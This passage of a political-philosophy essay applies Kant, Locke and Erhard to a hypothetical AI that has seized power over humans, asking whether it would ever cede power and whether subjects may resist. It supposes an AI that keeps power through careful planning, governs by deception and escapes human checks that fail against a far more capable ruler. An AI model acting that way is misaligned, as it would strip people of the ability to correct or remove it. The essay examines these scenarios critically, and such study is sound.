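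Independent human institutions may not supply the missing restraint either. Rost finds that safeguards such as accountability and the power to correct a ruler work independently of each other when rulers are only somewhat more capable than the people they govern. When the gap is very large, the safeguards start to fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the ruler is doing. An auditor, a judge and a journalist can each check a minister separately, but if none of them can follow an AI's decisions, having all three may protect people no better than having one.

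Kant also hoped that nature would prevent anyone from ruling the whole world. He thought a universal monarchy, being too large to govern, would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He relied on differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart. Size and language would hinder an AI less than they hindered human rulers.

### Why absolute rulers might give up power

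Kant does not expect subjects to put up with despotism forever. He argues that rulers have a duty to reform, and he offers some reasons to think that they will. In *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, Robert Taylor (2006) combines these reasons into a theory of how an absolute monarch could end his own rule without intending to.

Taylor starts from *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), where Kant praises a ruler who can say "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!" A monarch with a large, disciplined army can safely allow free discussion, while a republic of unenlightened citizens might censor ideas that offended them. Kant compares the restrictions on civil freedom to a hard shell around a seed. As people learn to think for themselves, they become able to govern themselves and outgrow the restrictions.

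The monarch allows this because he competes with other states. He removes restrictions on trade because a richer country can pay for a bigger army. Taylor suggests that the monarch tolerates minority religions to keep the peace and win the loyalty of prosperous believers, and that he permits a critical press to get ideas for improving his administration. Kant says that rulers of his day had no money for schools because they had already reserved it for the next war, but that they would still gain by letting citizens educate themselves (8:28).

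These reforms produce educated subjects but not a parliament with power. Allen Rosen, another Kant scholar, thinks that self-interest won't lead a monarch any further and that Kant must then hope for rulers with a better moral education. Taylor replies that kings also need money. A king might first create a weak assembly to hear complaints, then give it real powers so that people will accept higher taxes. The British parliament gained much of its power this way, and Kant's own example is Louis XVI and his debts.

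Taylor makes a good case that a king's need for money could lead him to give up power. An AI whose machines grew food, mined metals and built more machines would have no such need, so it would never have to offer Anna a vote in return for a loan. An AI that still depended on human workers might have to bargain with them, but only until it could replace them.

Rivalry between states would disappear if one AI ruled the planet. If several AIs ruled different countries, each would have to make its country stronger, but that might no longer require educating its people. Prussia gained from literate officers and prosperous merchants, whereas an AI ruler might gain more from another power station and regard schools as an expense. It might also get better advice from copies of itself than from a free press.

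Taylor's theory also depends on the monarch being short-sighted. Each concession helps him at the time, but he later discovers that he has given away his power. An AI could read Kant's account of Louis XVI before deciding whether to call an assembly. If it planned carefully and wanted to keep power, it would avoid the king's mistake, which benefited his people.

In *Obedience, Justice & Progress*, Hoffman (2009) doubts that these pressures are reliable even with human rulers. Kant thinks hardship forces selfish people to accept law, but a head of state can have enough power to indulge his selfishness without suffering hardship. If he and the legislature are corrupt, obedient subjects could wait forever for change. Hoffman concludes that people may resist when a constitution restricts or destroys the means of future change, for example by denying free speech.

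This argument is stronger against an AI than against eighteenth-century kings, who did run out of money. But Kant bases the duty to obey on the need for a common judge, not on a promise of progress, and subjects with no hope of reform still need a judge. He also says that nature's guarantee of peace is too uncertain to let anyone predict the future, but certain enough to give us a duty to work for peace. An AI might reform its state out of duty if it has a conscience, but otherwise it might have no reason to.

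### A right to resist that survives defeat

John Locke allows the defeated more than Kant does. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner sign it over at knifepoint. Neither gains any title. If the conquered have no court to turn to, they may "appeal to heaven", Locke's phrase for taking up arms, and so may their children. A usurper has no right to rule until the people are free to consent and actually do. On this view, an AI that had governed for two centuries would still need its subjects' free consent, however good its courts were.

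Locke gives the majority an important role in deciding when to resist. *Rights and Revolution* argues instead that a minority may revolt against a tyranny whatever the majority thinks, as long as the minority is large enough to have a reasonable chance of success.

Erhard asks what kind of injustice justifies a revolution. In *Über das Recht des Volks zu einer Revolution* (On the Right of the People to a Revolution, 1795), he argues that force alone cannot cancel a right, and that I need not obey a command that merely compels me and does not bind me morally. Widmer (2025) explains in *Johann Benjamin Erhard's critical account of state legitimacy* that Erhard makes a state's right to use coercion depend on its ability to secure human rights.

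Clarke (2023), in *Erhard on recognition, revolution, and natural law*, reconstructs the argument as an answer to people who said that a victim of injustice should not expose innocent neighbours to the anarchy of revolution to put it right. Erhard agrees if the injustice comes from an official or an ordinary law, since the victim can appeal to the state's more basic principles. But the basic laws themselves may deny that some people are persons. Erhard contrasts an innocent man whom a court condemns to forced labour with a man born a serf under a constitution that permits serfdom. The serf suffers an injustice to "the humanity in my person" as well as to himself. A state with such laws is no longer a state but "a hell from which human beings ought to save themselves".

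Erhard's test would allow people to overthrow an AI whose constitution made them its property. It would probably also allow them to overthrow a gentler AI whose constitution permanently forbade them to advance their knowledge of law, religion or morals, because Erhard gives such a ban as another example of grounds for revolution. This is more protection than Kant offers. But if the AI's constitution recognised everyone's rights and its drones regularly violated those rights, Erhard's theory would, oddly, seem to require patience.

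None of these theories can make a hopeless revolt succeed. *Rights and Revolution* holds that people with no reasonable prospect of success may not revolt, for the same reasons they may not start a hopeless war. Locke's followers might therefore tell Anna to stay at home, just as Kant would. Erhard is bolder, because he thinks nothing could be morally worse than a state whose basic laws degrade humanity. That is hard to accept if the AI would respond to a revolt by killing everyone, since no one would be left whose dignity a revolution could restore.

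A right to resist matters even when nobody can use it to win. *Rights and Revolution* treats the chance of success as irrelevant to whether a regime is legitimate, so people with no chance of overthrowing the AI may still have no duty to leave it in power. Anna could then hide a neighbour from its drones or teach her children how to repair its power lines for a future revolt, and if the AI punished her, it would wrong her again. If a solar storm knocked out half its data centres thirty years later, Locke would let her grandchildren use the opportunity to overthrow it, whereas Kant would want them to help repair the data centres if the regime counted as a state.

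The drawback of this additional protection is that it relies on the private judgement Kant feared. Anna and Bruno may disagree about whether their ruler has forfeited its authority, and a right that lasts for generations gives every later faction a reason to fight. This is a strong argument for Kant's view when the usurper is human, since the dynasty may fall or reform, but it is weaker when the usurper is an AI that could rule forever, because people might never get another chance to correct a mistake.

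### What the humanity formula adds

Kant's ethics may protect people where his theory of right does not. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). By humanity he means the rational nature that lets a being set its own ends. If an AI is a person, this formula binds it before, during and after a takeover, so it has duties to its subjects even if they must obey it.

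Kant's formula of humanity forbids more than the conditions for being a state. An AI could run honest courts and still manipulate people into liking its laws. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that someone who makes a false promise uses the other person merely as a means, because that person could not agree to being treated that way. The same argument condemns an AI that governs through deception, even if the deception makes people happier.

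A paternal AI would also fail in its duty of beneficence, even if it meant to be kind. Kant says in the Doctrine of Virtue, the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, that we can't benefit someone by forcing our own idea of happiness on him, unless he is a young child or insane (6:454).

The formula also binds people who might help the AI. Kant's theory of right left unclear whether the clerk should obey a new regime's order to list its opponents. If he knows that the regime will kill the people he lists, the formula gives him a strong reason to refuse, because he would be helping to sacrifice them to the regime's purposes. The formula can therefore give some content to Kant's unexplained exception for "inner morality". It also applies to developers who build a dangerous AI for profit and impose the risk on people who could not agree to it.

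Anna also has a duty to herself. Kant warns against servility and says that we should not let others trample on our rights with impunity (6:436). The Doctrine of Right includes a duty not to make oneself a mere means for others (6:236). Anna may obey the AI's laws, but she must not come to think of herself as its pet. It is less clear whether this duty ever requires her to disobey, since Kant never says that it overrides the ban on resistance.

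Erhard makes respect for persons a condition of valid law. Kant does not, because that would make subjects judges in their own cause. For Kant, therefore, an AI that violates the humanity formula governs wrongly, but the violation does not release anyone from its laws.

Nobody can enforce the protection that Kant's formula of humanity gives, because Kant thinks no one can force another to adopt an end. An AI that accepted the formula would still be safer than one that obeyed the law only while someone could punish it. If the AI is a person, the formula also forbids people to treat it merely as a tool. If it is a thing, the formula protects people only by binding those who build and use it.
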